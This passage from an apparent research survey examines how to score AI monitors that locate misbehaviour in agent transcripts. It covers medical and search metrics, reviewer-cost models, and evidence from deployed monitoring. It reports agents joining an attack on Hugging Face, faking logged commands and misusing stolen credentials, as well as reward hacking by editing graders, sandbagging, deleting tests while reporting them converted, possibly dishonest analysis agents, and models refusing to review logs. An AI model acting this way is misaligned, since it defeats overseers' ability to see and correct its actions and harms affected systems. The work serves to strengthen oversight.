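TRAIL's labels are sometimes inconsistent about the location of an error. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments in four consecutive steps. The annotators marked the tool call as the error in the first two steps, but in the other two they marked the model message that produced the arguments. TRAIL gives the message and the call separate identifiers, so a monitor that always flagged the message would match only two of the four labels. Treating a message, its tool call and the result as one step would remove this inconsistency.

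The error types also overlap. Annotators gave one model message both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" because the agent had answered without using a search tool. In another transcript, an annotator accused the agent of repeating a search with an empty query, but the agent had made two searches with real terms, and the second sensibly broadened the first. These are individual examples, so they do not show how common such faults are.

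Madvil and colleagues also found 44 transcripts that annotators rated 3.5 or higher out of 5 overall despite marking errors in them. Three had a perfect rating, and the labelled error in one of those three was a missing formatting tag. Such labels may be correct but mark trivial errors.

### Content-blind rules for token spans

These audits score steps, turns or agents. A content-blind rule for token spans needs a length as well as a position, because longer marks are more likely to overlap the misbehaviour by chance. In the constructed transcript of 200,000 tokens, a randomly placed mark of 2,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of touching the deleted log, and one of 20,000 tokens has a 10% chance.

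A fair comparison is therefore a random span of the same length as the monitor's. If the monitor makes several marks, the scorer can move all of them by the same random distance, wrapping around from the end of the transcript to the beginning. This preserves the lengths of the marks and the gaps between them. If the monitor marks m of T tokens and the offending spans contain G tokens, the shifted marks have on average mG/T true positives. Their expected scores are

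F1 = 2mG / (T(m + G)), PRO = m / T.

| Monitor | F1 | F1 after shifting | Lift | PRO | PRO after shifting | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Monitor C, which marks everything, gets no lift on either score. This is a large change for PRO, where C had the highest raw score. The subtraction still penalises false marks only mildly, since marking another 20,000 tokens that contain no misbehaviour would lower the lift by 0.10. The subtraction also leaves Monitor A ahead of Monitor B on F1, because shifting the marks does not change the weight that F1 gives to long spans.

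To check whether offences tend to fall in the same part of each transcript, the scorer needs a positional rule that marks a span of fixed length at the start, middle or end of every transcript. Shifted marks cannot show this. The scorer should choose the position and length using half of the transcripts, then test the rule on the other half.

The baselines should include marking the whole transcript. Xu and Gao show why with Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a team were at fault. Blaming every agent gave a pooled F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. Yet GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of cases, compared with only 1.5% for blaming every agent. If the test set includes clean transcripts, the baselines should also include marking nothing.

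A stricter baseline would place random marks only in text that the agent wrote. This takes no understanding of the content, because the log records who wrote each passage. If the agent wrote a tenth of the tokens and all the misbehaviour is in that tenth, a random token from the agent's text is ten times as likely to be part of the misbehaviour as a random token from the whole transcript. A monitor that cannot beat this baseline may have learned only to distinguish commands from program output.

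## Models of review cost

If a monitor beats a content-blind rule, its marks carry information, but they may not save a reviewer any time. Radiologists face a similar problem when a program identifies which patients are ill and where their lesions are, because a doctor still has to check its marks. The curves used to evaluate these programs score the flag and the location together. Researchers in search and software debugging have also counted the effort of following a pointer.

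### Scoring a flag and a location together

When a lesion can only be in one known place, the reader only has to rate how likely it is to be there. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) describes the usual score for this case, the ROC curve, which plots the share of diseased images the reader flags against the share of healthy images she flags at each threshold. The area under this curve is the AUC. When the reader has to search the image, researchers use the localization ROC curve (LROC) instead. The reader gives each image one rating and one location, and a diseased image counts as a success only if the rating passes the threshold and the location is right.

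Whether a location counts as correct depends on the tolerance. In *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* (2024), three observers searched simulated breast images for a sphere 3 mm across. A location counted as correct if it was within 2 mm of the sphere's centre, a tolerance equal to the radius plus 0.5 mm for human error.

A small test set shows how these scores work for transcripts. It has two bad transcripts and two clean ones, and the monitor attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every mark.

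| Transcript | Offending spans | Confidence of correct marks | Confidence of false marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9, 0.7 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 0.8, 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | none | none |

Each transcript's rating is its highest mark. The bad transcript has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a bad and a clean transcript, so the ROC area is 0.75. The LROC area also requires the highest mark in the bad transcript to be in the right place. In transcript 2 it is in the wrong place, so only two of the four pairs count and the LROC area is 0.50. A monitor that always rated bad transcripts above clean ones but always pointed to the wrong passage would have an ROC area of 1 and an LROC area of 0.

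LROC suits a transcript with one offence. The free-response ROC curve (FROC) allows any number of marks. For each confidence z, it plots

spans found = offending spans marked with confidence z or higher / all offending spans,

false marks per transcript = false marks with confidence z or higher / all transcripts.

| Lowest confidence reported | Share of spans found | False marks per transcript |
|---|---|---|
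| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Like any score that counts regions, the curve needs a matching rule. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* (Park, 2024) describes the one used in LUNA16, a contest on finding lung nodules. A mark matches a nodule if the distance between their centres is less than the nodule's radius. Under this rule, Monitor A finds one of the three offences in the constructed transcript and Monitor B finds all three, and neither makes a false mark. Monitor C's single huge mark is false unless its centre, the middle of the transcript, falls inside an offence.

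The number of false marks has no upper limit, so the area under the FROC curve has no fixed scale. LUNA16 instead averages the share of nodules found at seven preset rates, from 0.125 to 8 false marks per scan. In the small test set, presets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3, or 0.67, while presets of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 give 0.50. Park warns that this makes studies with different presets hard to compare.

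He also shows that the horizontal axis, false marks per scan, depends on how many nodules the test scans contain. Suppose a program finds 90% of nodules and half its marks are correct. It makes 1.8 false marks per scan if each scan has two nodules, and 9 if each has ten. By this measure, a transcript monitor would likewise look worse on runs with many offences.

The alternative FROC curve (AFROC) keeps the share of spans found but plots it against the share of clean transcripts with at least one false mark. Both axes then run from 0 to 1. The area is the chance that a random offending span gets a higher confidence than the highest false mark in a random clean transcript. An unmarked span ranks below every mark, and a tie counts as half. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, write the area as

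P(win) + (p + 1)P₀ / 2,

where P(win) is the chance that the span is marked, the clean transcript has a false mark, and the span's mark is higher. The share of spans marked is p, and P₀ is the share of clean transcripts without a mark. In the example this is 1/8 + (0.75 + 1) × 0.5/2, or 0.56. A monitor that never marks anything gets 0.50.

A test set with very few clean transcripts needs a different comparison. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans, had very few clean cases in its detection analysis and therefore counted false marks from all cases. Doing the same here raises the area to 0.63, so anyone publishing an area should state which transcripts the false marks came from.

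Transcripts with more offences count for more in both curves. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* uses a weighted version in which the weights of each patient's lesions add up to 1. If the offences in each transcript are weighted the same way, each offence in transcript 1 counts for a third, and the share found at the lowest threshold rises from 0.75 to (2/3 + 1)/2, or 0.83.

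AFROC's main weakness for a reviewer is that it counts a clean transcript with fifty false marks the same as one with a single false mark. FROC counts every false mark but ignores how the marks are spread across transcripts. In Park's example, 100 scans average one false mark each, either because every scan has one or because one scan has all 100. If these were transcripts, a reviewer who spends five minutes opening each marked transcript and three minutes on each mark would need 800 minutes in the first case and 305 in the second.

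Sun and colleagues assume that false marks on clean cases follow a Poisson distribution. Under that assumption, if clean transcripts have λ false marks on average, the share with at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). With an average of 0.05, 4.9% of clean transcripts are flagged, and with an average of 1, 63% are. The formula assumes that one false mark does not make another more likely. That is doubtful for agents, since an innocent but unusual run could set off many marks, so it is safer to report both the average number of false marks and the share of clean transcripts flagged.

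Medical studies often report detection and location separately. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (2025), a paper on objects left inside patients, scores detection by AUC and location by FROC. Sun and colleagues write that the share found at one fixed false-positive rate is easy to interpret and preferable for a particular application. A team that knows how many false marks it can check per day could read that share off the FROC curve.

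### Entry points and reading time

These curves treat every mark as equally expensive to check. Search researchers had to drop that assumption when they began to score systems that return passages of long documents. In INEX, a contest of this kind, assessors highlighted the relevant text in Wikipedia articles and also chose a best entry point, the best place to start reading. Kamps, Pehcevski and colleagues (2008), in *INEX 2007 Evaluation Measures*, give a system that points d characters away from it a score of

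(n − d)/n if d ≤ n, and 0 otherwise,

where n is about a screenful of text, or 1,000 characters. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens. A monitor that points 100 tokens before the deleted log would score 0.6. It would also score 0.6 for pointing 100 tokens after the start of the span, although the span is only 60 tokens long and a reviewer who reads forwards from there would never see it.

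Kamps and colleagues found their window quite lenient, because many best entry points lie near the start of an article and the articles are not very long. The same window would be strict in a 200,000-token transcript.

A score based on how people read can treat a pointer before an offence differently from one after it. In *Tolerance to Irrelevance*, de Vries, Kazai and Lalmas assume that the user starts at the suggested point and reads forwards until she reaches something relevant or runs out of patience. For video, they set this patience at 10 to 15 seconds, plus about 3 seconds to get oriented, and they suggest trying a range of values because users differ. Suppose a reviewer reads 333 tokens a minute and gives up after two minutes. If she starts 600 tokens before an offence, she reaches it in 1.8 minutes, but if she starts 700 tokens before it, she gives up without finding it. De Vries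 and colleagues also count a passage as irrelevant once the user has seen it, so five marks on one offence are credited only once.

What a reviewer reads after the marked text matters just as much. In *Expected reading effort in focused retrieval evaluation*, Arvola, Kekäläinen and Junkkari (2010) count the characters a user reads if she starts with the marked text, then returns to the beginning and reads the rest in order. They object that an F-score over characters ignores this order because it treats the text as a set. With Monitor B, a reviewer has read all three offences after 5,230 tokens. With Monitor A, she finishes the rigged tests after 9,540 tokens and may have to read up to 190,460 more to find the other two offences.

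Time-biased gain combines what the user finds with when she finds it. As *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (2014) explains, it uses a function G(t) for the total benefit by time t and a decay D(t) for the chance that the user is still reading then. If each offence is worth one unit and she recognises offence k at time tₖ, the score is

Σₖ D(tₖ), for example with D(t) = 2^(−t/h),

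where h is the time by which half of all users have stopped. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) gives the time to process a document of l words as al + b, where a is the reading time per word and b a constant for making the judgement.

This example uses h = 30 minutes and b = 0, and assumes that the reviewer recognises an offence when she reaches the end of its mark. If Monitor B's marks come in the order deleted log, false report, rigged tests, she recognises the offences after 0.2, 1.4 and 15.7 minutes. The score is 1.00 + 0.97 + 0.70, or 2.66. Monitor A scores 0.52. Monitor C scores 0.03 if the offences end a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the transcript. Each score is the average number of offences a reviewer finds before she stops. *Time-Biased Gain* (Clarke, 2013) describes such meaningful units as an advantage over measures that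 need arbitrary normalisation.

Dividing the gain by the effort is simpler. Jiang and Allan show in *Adaptive Effort for Search Evaluation Metrics* that many search scores have this form but assume that every result takes the same effort. On the constructed transcript, A yields 2.1 offences per hour of reading, B 11.5 and C 0.3.

Jiang and Allan's data also show that effort is hard to estimate. In records of 80 search sessions, the length of a web page did not predict how long people spent on it (a correlation of 0.02). Relevance predicted it better, though weakly (0.27). People spent an estimated 9.8 seconds on an irrelevant result, 23.0 on a relevant one and 37.6 on a highly relevant one. They suspect that navigation text obscures the length of a page's main content. Program output may have the same effect in a transcript, since a reviewer can skim a long file listing much faster than an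 argument.

Better values for review effort improved one score only modestly. Its correlation with users' ratings of their own search performance rose from 0.40 to 0.46 when it counted a relevant result as four times the effort of an irrelevant one, and to 0.44 when it used the estimated times. Some simpler scores got worse with these times, so a more detailed model of effort doesn't always improve a score.

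### Ranked steps in software debugging

A fault-localization tool ranks the parts of a program, such as its statements, by how likely each is to contain a bug. The developer reads down the list until she reaches the faulty one. The same scores apply to a monitor that ranks the steps of a transcript:

- Top-N is the share of faults for which a faulty part is among the first N in the list.
- The EXAM score is the rank of the first faulty part divided by the number of parts.
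- Wasted effort is the number of sound parts the developer reads before the first faulty one.

Suppose a transcript has 150 steps and the monitor ranks an offending step sixth. The monitor fails at Top-5 and succeeds at Top-10. Its EXAM score is 6/150, or 4%, and its wasted effort is 5 steps. If the transcript had 1,500 steps and the offending step still ranked sixth, the EXAM score would fall to 0.4%, although the reviewer would read the same number of steps. Wasted effort and Top-N therefore measure the reviewer's work better than the EXAM score does.

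The scoring method needs a rule for steps with tied ratings. A monitor that rates steps from 1 to 10 may give twenty steps the same top rating when only one is offending. If the reviewer reads those twenty in random order, she will read an average of 9.5 other steps before reaching the offending one.

Counting steps also ignores their length. Five innocent steps of 8 tokens each take seven seconds to read at 333 tokens a minute, but if one of them is a tool result of 8,000 tokens, they take 24 minutes. It therefore makes sense to measure wasted effort on transcripts in tokens. All three scores stop at the first fault, so they suit a reviewer who only wants to confirm that something is wrong.

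### The expected cost of one transcript

The reading time for each of the three monitors is the number of tokens it marked divided by an assumed speed of 333 tokens (about 250 words) a minute.

| Monitor | Marked tokens | Reading time | Offences in the marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,540 | 29 minutes | 1 |
| B | 5,230 | 16 minutes | 3 |
| C | 200,000 | 600 minutes | 3 |

A fuller cost adds the time to open the transcript and learn what the task was, a margin of context around each mark, any reading after the marks fail, and the loss from offences that the reviewer never finds:

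cost = c + S/v + q(T − S)/v + MK.

Opening the transcript takes c minutes. T is the transcript's length in tokens, S is the length of the marks with their margins, and v is the reading speed. q is the chance that the reviewer goes on to read the rest. K is the average number of offences still not found at the end, and M is the loss from each one, in minutes of reviewer time.

Suppose that c is 5 minutes, the margin is 333 tokens on each side of a mark, and the reviewer never reads beyond that margin. Monitor A's total for its single mark is then 5 + 10,206/333, or 36 minutes, plus 2M for the two offences it missed. Monitor B's total for its three marks is 5 + 7,228/333, or 27 minutes, and it misses nothing. Monitor C's total is 606 minutes. B has the lowest total whatever the value of M. A's total is lower than C's as long as M, the penalty for a missed offence, is less than 285 minutes,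 which is surely too low for serious sabotage but may be about right for a sloppy report.

The chance q that the reviewer reads the rest of the transcript can matter more than everything else in the formula. Suppose a monitor marks a 300-token passage in the wrong place. The reviewer needs 8 minutes to open the transcript and read the mark with its margins. Reading the rest would take another 598 minutes, so even a 10% chance of doing so adds about an hour to the expected review time. She should read on only if the expected loss from stopping is greater than 598 minutes of her time. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the transcript contains one undiscovered offence, the loss M from missing it would have to exceed 598/0.05 minutes, or about 200 hours.

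### Costs at a realistic base rate

Most transcripts that a deployed monitor reads are probably clean. Let N be the number of transcripts, b the base rate, r the share of bad transcripts the monitor flags and f the share of clean ones it flags. If an alert takes t₁ minutes to confirm or t₀ minutes to dismiss, the total review time is

N[b r t₁ + (1 − b) f t₀].

Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and the monitor flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the clean ones. It raises 80 true alerts and 495 false ones, so about one alert in seven is true. If a true alert takes as long to review as Monitor B's marks, 27 minutes, confirming all 80 takes 36 hours. If a false alert contains one 300-token mark and takes 8 minutes, dismissing all 495 takes 66 hours. Halving the time to dismiss a false alert would therefore save almost twice as many hours as halving the time to confirm a true one.

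If a monitor gave only a verdict, the reviewer would have to read 575 whole transcripts, which would take about 5,800 hours if they were all as long as the constructed transcript. Locations would reduce that to about 100 hours, but only if she trusted them enough not to read further. Reading one in ten of the false alerts to the end would add 493 hours. The monitor would also miss 20 bad transcripts, and better locations would not help her find those.

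Naagarajan and Streif give real figures for a detector of failed customer-service runs, which are ordinary failures rather than misbehaviour. In its test set 87% of the runs had failed, and its precision was 0.98 when it flagged 10% of successful runs. They then calculated what the same detector would achieve at lower failure rates, using

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

| Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Precision if 5% fail | Precision if 1% fail |
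|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.2% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 57.6% | 0.38 | 0.10 |

One recommendation is to set the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle, but the cost formula can also guide the choice. Among 10,000 runs of which 1% fail, the stricter threshold removes 495 false alerts but misses 5.6 more failures, which is 88 fewer false alerts for each extra missed failure. If each false alert takes 8 minutes to review, the stricter threshold is better when missing a failed run does less harm than losing about 12 hours of reviewer time.

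### When the prices are uncertain

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for transcripts, and the loss M is partly a value judgement. Some errors in estimating them matter less than others. If the reviewer read twice as fast, for example, the loss at which C's total falls below A's would drop from 285 minutes to 142, but monitor B would still have a lower total than both.

The gap between A and B depends more on the assumption that she reads each mark to the end. If she recognises the rigged tests after 333 tokens, she can stop there. Without opening time or margins, A would then take 1 minute to find one offence and B would take 2.4 minutes to find three. B would still find 1.3 times as many offences per minute as A, compared with 5.5 times as many when she reads everything.

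The ranking of the two monitors could even reverse if the evidence is far from the marked passage. Monitor B marks the agent's false report but not the tool result that proves it false. If the reviewer has to search for that result, and finds it on average halfway through the unread text, she needs another 289 minutes, which raises B's cost from 27 minutes to 316. If A's mark needs no such search, A has the lower cost whenever a missed offence costs less than 140 minutes. If B had also cited the tool result, the reviewer could have read a 500-token passage with its margins in three and a half minutes. A scorer who wants to encourage such citations should count the evidence a reviewer needs as part of the correct answer.

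Because the unit costs are uncertain, a table of total costs over a range of values is more useful than a single total. The figures below are in minutes per transcript, and the last column is the loss if nobody reviews the transcript.

| Loss per missed offence | A | B | B, with a search for evidence | C | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 27 | 316 | 606 | 30 |
| 60 | 156 | 27 | 316 | 606 | 180 |
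| 200 | 436 | 27 | 316 | 606 | 600 |
| 600 | 1,236 | 27 | 316 | 606 | 1,800 |

Each column is a straight line in M that starts at the review time and has the number of missed offences as its slope. A benchmark can therefore publish those two numbers for each monitor and let readers choose M. Two lines cross where M equals the difference in review time divided by the difference in missed offences. The benchmark should also publish the number of marks, their length and the share of clean transcripts flagged, so that a team with a different reading speed or base rate can recalculate the review time.

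## Evidence from human reviewers and deployed monitoring

The cost models assume that marks save a reviewer time and that she judges the marked text correctly. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions on people who check language model output, but they used short texts with ordinary errors, not agent transcripts.

### People checking text with highlights

In *HoT* (2025), 63 undergraduate and graduate students each checked ten language-model answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The study used 120 answers with highlights marking the facts from the question that the model had relied on, and the same 120 answers with the highlights removed. The students checked the highlighted answers faster. The highlights mark supporting facts rather than mistakes, so they are more like the evidence a monitor cites than the misbehaviour it flags.

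Faster checking is useful only if the reviewer still catches errors. *HoT* cites Ramírez and colleagues (2019), who found that good highlights reduced the time and effort of classifying texts but poor ones made people less accurate. *HoT* therefore reports the students' accuracy separately for right and wrong answers.

Overall accuracy can hide the harm that highlights do. Suppose highlights make a reviewer more trusting, so that the share of right answers she accepts rises from 80% to 90%, but the share of wrong answers she catches falls from 70% to 60%. If half the answers are right, her overall accuracy is 75% with or without highlights. If nine in ten are right, highlights raise her accuracy from 79% to 87%, even though she misses more errors. Experiments with transcript monitors should therefore report the reviewer's accuracy separately for true alerts, false alerts, and offences the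 monitor did not flag.

The way a monitor displays its marks could also affect the result. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) compares three displays of the same predictions, so any difference between them must come from the presentation. GPT-5 wrote answers to questions about the documents of a fictional company, so that people had to consult the documents rather than rely on what they already knew. GPT-5 also labelled each sentence as supported by the documents, contradicted by them or impossible to verify. It labelled 96.5% of 605 sentences correctly, which leaves about 21 wrong labels across 100 answers.

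To test a localization score, an experimenter would keep the display fixed and change the marks. One group of reviewers could get the constructed transcript with Monitor A's marks, another with Monitor B's, a third with randomly shifted marks and a fourth with none. The time each group took and the offences it found would show whether token F1 or a region-weighted score better predicts how much a monitor helps reviewers.

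*QE4PE* (2025) comes closest to this design. Professional editors corrected machine translations in which either people or software had highlighted suspected errors. The human highlights brought only limited gains over the automatic ones, and the editors did not distinguish between the two in their assessments. The benefit of highlights depended on the subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed. The study concludes that accuracy may not be what matters most to the usefulness of highlights, and suggests pairing each one with a proposed correction that justifies it.

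Accuracy probably matters more for a transcript monitor than for translation highlights, especially recall over offences. An editor has to read the whole translation, so she can still notice an error that nobody highlighted, but a reviewer who reads only the marked parts of a 200,000-token transcript can't notice an offence outside them. If the translation finding did hold for transcripts, a monitor could gain several points of F1 without helping its reviewers. The suggestion about corrections applies more easily to transcripts, since a monitor could attach the tool result that proves a report false.

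### The hours behind the labels

Seven experts labelled 2,790 transcripts for TELBench, and Wang and colleagues report that each spent over 300 hours on the work. That is at least 2,100 hours in total, or 45 minutes of careful reading per transcript. Two experts checked each transcript, so each spent about 23 minutes on it on average.

This is the price of having experts check language models' suggestions, not of having them search unaided. The suggestions were meant to have high recall, and the experts could add errors that the models had missed, but an expert given a list may still look less hard for errors that are not on it. Having some experts label a sample without the list would show how many errors this procedure misses.

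At the reading speed assumed earlier, 333 tokens a minute, a person can read about 15,000 tokens in 45 minutes. The benchmark's single prompts averaged between 5,600 and 14,000 tokens per transcript, so the experts had time for between one and three readings. At the experts' rate per token, labelling the constructed transcript would take between 11 and 27 hours. Reviewers also spend time on transcripts that are later discarded from a benchmark. The 2,100 hours come to just over two hours for each of the 1,000 transcripts in the final test set.

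### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The misbehaviour was deliberate, since agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

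Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, according to Hall and Thompson (2026) in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* At 333 tokens a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read a million tokens. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

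The investigators instead had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the material and pick out a small number of passages for people to inspect. This cost roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript, although part of that went on analysing the message board. METR thinks a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to verify the selected passages but found many hard to interpret without extensive context. The cost formula allowed a margin of 333 tokens on each side of a mark, but when an agent acts on another agent's message, the explanation may be in a different transcript, outside any such margin.

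METR lists several errors by the analysis agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR judged that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Changing the prompts improved the results somewhat.

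An analysis agent can also find the right passage and misjudge it. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. An analysis agent found the episode, but its write-up did not make clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The first analysis agent would get full credit on every overlap score, but a reviewer who trusted its write-up could have dismissed a real offence. A scorer should check a monitor's explanation separately from the location it reports, for example by asking reviewers to judge the conduct from the monitor's report alone.

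The investigators also could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A dishonest monitor could score well on ordinary test cases and still steer reviewers away from particular offences. Average localization scores would reveal this only if the test set included offences that the monitor had a reason to hide.

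The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had learned to make one command appear in the log while a different one ran, and METR found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor cannot mark the text of an offending command that is absent from the log. Annotators could instead label the step where the false entry appears or the earlier step where the agent set up the substitution, and a benchmark with such cases should specify which step counts as correct. Other transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity or appeared to end early, so they may contain no step to label for the misbehaviour.

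The investigators sorted the board's messages with an automated classifier. It was especially unreliable at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, and they merged the two categories in their graph. A benchmark that requires a monitor to give both the location and the exact type of an offence would penalise it for the same confusion, even if the reviewer would respond the same way to either type.

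### Detection in labelled logs

METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of agent logs from software and research tasks. Human reviewers labelled a subset for misbehaviour, and METR tested how well language models could identify the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

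At a setting that flagged 5% of innocent logs, the strongest models caught nearly all the logs with reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of those with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). These figures count whole logs, so they measure detection but not whether the models located the misbehaviour within a log.

One reward-hacking case shows what a location score would add. OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. It found that its code and the grader shared a software library, and changed the grading function so that every answer would pass. It also wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept everything. All the models that reviewed the log detected the cheating, but a model could have done so from that statement alone, without finding the edit to the grading function. A reviewer needs the edit to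 undo the damage and the reasoning to establish intent.

The sandbagging cases are harder to label by location. Researchers typically produced them by instructing an agent to sabotage its task, then deleting references to that instruction from its reasoning. They know that the run contains sabotage, but would still have to work out which steps were the sabotage. Some sabotage may also be an omission, such as a test the agent chose not to run.

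Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the models they tested do not seem practical where someone must catch nearly all misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The second task is easier because errors can be corrected for on average. If a monitor flags a share p of all transcripts, r of the bad ones and f of the clean ones, then the base rate is

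b = (p − f) / (r − f).

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of bad transcripts (r), 5% of good ones (f), and 6.5% of all deployed transcripts. The estimated base rate of misbehaviour is then (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%, though this doesn't identify which flagged transcripts are bad. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If f were really 6%, the same 6.5% would imply a base rate of only 0.7%. This method therefore needs an accurate false-positive rate from transcripts like the deployed ones, since the rate on benchmark tasks may differ.

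Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept theirs close to METR's original so that the results could be compared. In deployment, a refusal leaves the transcript unchecked. Anyone scoring a monitor should therefore publish its refusal rate and count a refusal on a transcript that contains misbehaviour as a miss.

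### Monitoring real coding sessions

Agents may cheat more on benchmark tasks than in ordinary work, or less. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model judged each session for monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, and overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is.

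| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The SWE-chat percentages correspond to about 95 sessions with severe evasion and 86 with severe overselling. Not all of these are deliberate. A case counts as severe if the conduct was blatant and persistent, the transcript contains evidence of malicious intent, or the consequences were serious, such as deploying unreviewed code. Overselling also includes statements that are merely overconfident.

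For each behaviour, the judge reports whether it is present, whether the decision was a "tough call" and whether the case is severe. These labels apply to the whole session, so the rates don't measure localization. The tough-call and severity labels would still be useful alongside labels that mark where the misbehaviour occurs. A scorer could give severe offences more weight and report tough calls separately, so that a monitor's rank does not depend on cases that annotators found hard to decide.

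In one published example, the offence is spread over several places. An agent had to update a set of tests, failed to convert one and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but listed the tests as converted in its summary to the user. As with the false report in the constructed transcript, the proof lies outside the misleading statement, so if only the summary were labelled, a mark on the deletion would count as a false positive.

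Zhang designed the judging instructions to avoid false positives, especially in severe cases. That makes the reported cases more trustworthy, but such caution usually means missing some real ones, so the true rates may be higher. Comparing coding models by these rates would also be unfair, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

### Layers of monitors before a human

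OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out how the company monitors its internal traffic, so that responders can intervene before an incident escalates. Four automated layers come before the human response:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
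- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

In a system of this kind, an early layer's mistake can limit what later layers can catch. If each layer examined only what the previous one passed on, and each passed on 95% of the misbehaviour it received, 81% would reach a human. Location errors can also carry forward, because an investigator that starts from the wrong passage may clear a bad run even if the first alert was justified. It would therefore be worth scoring the location each layer passes to the next, as well as the one that reaches a human.

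OpenAI evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. The detection rate on recorded incidents is the share of known incidents that would raise an alert. It does not measure how often alerts point to the right passage, and it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Simulated attacks are better for measuring localization because their designers can record which steps carry out the attack. But planted attacks may be easier for a monitor than natural ones, as injected errors are for some classifiers.

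Human reviewers can add a great deal to automated monitoring. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic applied its pre-deployment audit to three saboteur models. The automated auditor's metrics and written report exposed only one of them. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. The automated report contained no conclusions from those transcripts. With only three models, this is anecdotal evidence that ranking is useful, but it suggests testing a monitor together with the person who reads its output.

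### Offences in text that nobody reads

Records from deployed monitoring mostly cover the transcripts that a monitor flagged. Reviewers can count the false alarms among these, but they rarely read the rest, so nobody knows how many offences the monitor missed.

The same gap exists inside a flagged transcript if the reviewer reads only the marked text. Monitor A marks only the rigged tests, so she confirms those and closes the case. Monitor B also marks the deleted log and the false report, and she confirms all three offences. Every alert from both monitors has then been confirmed, and neither monitor has a known miss. Monitor A's two misses would be found only if someone read the rest of the transcript.

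Using confirmed marks as gold labels for a new benchmark would make this worse. If Monitor A had supplied the labels, only the rigged tests would count as an offence, and Monitor B's correct marks on the other two offences would count as false positives. Labels for comparing monitors therefore need to come from complete readings of the transcripts, or at least from the combined marks of several different monitors.

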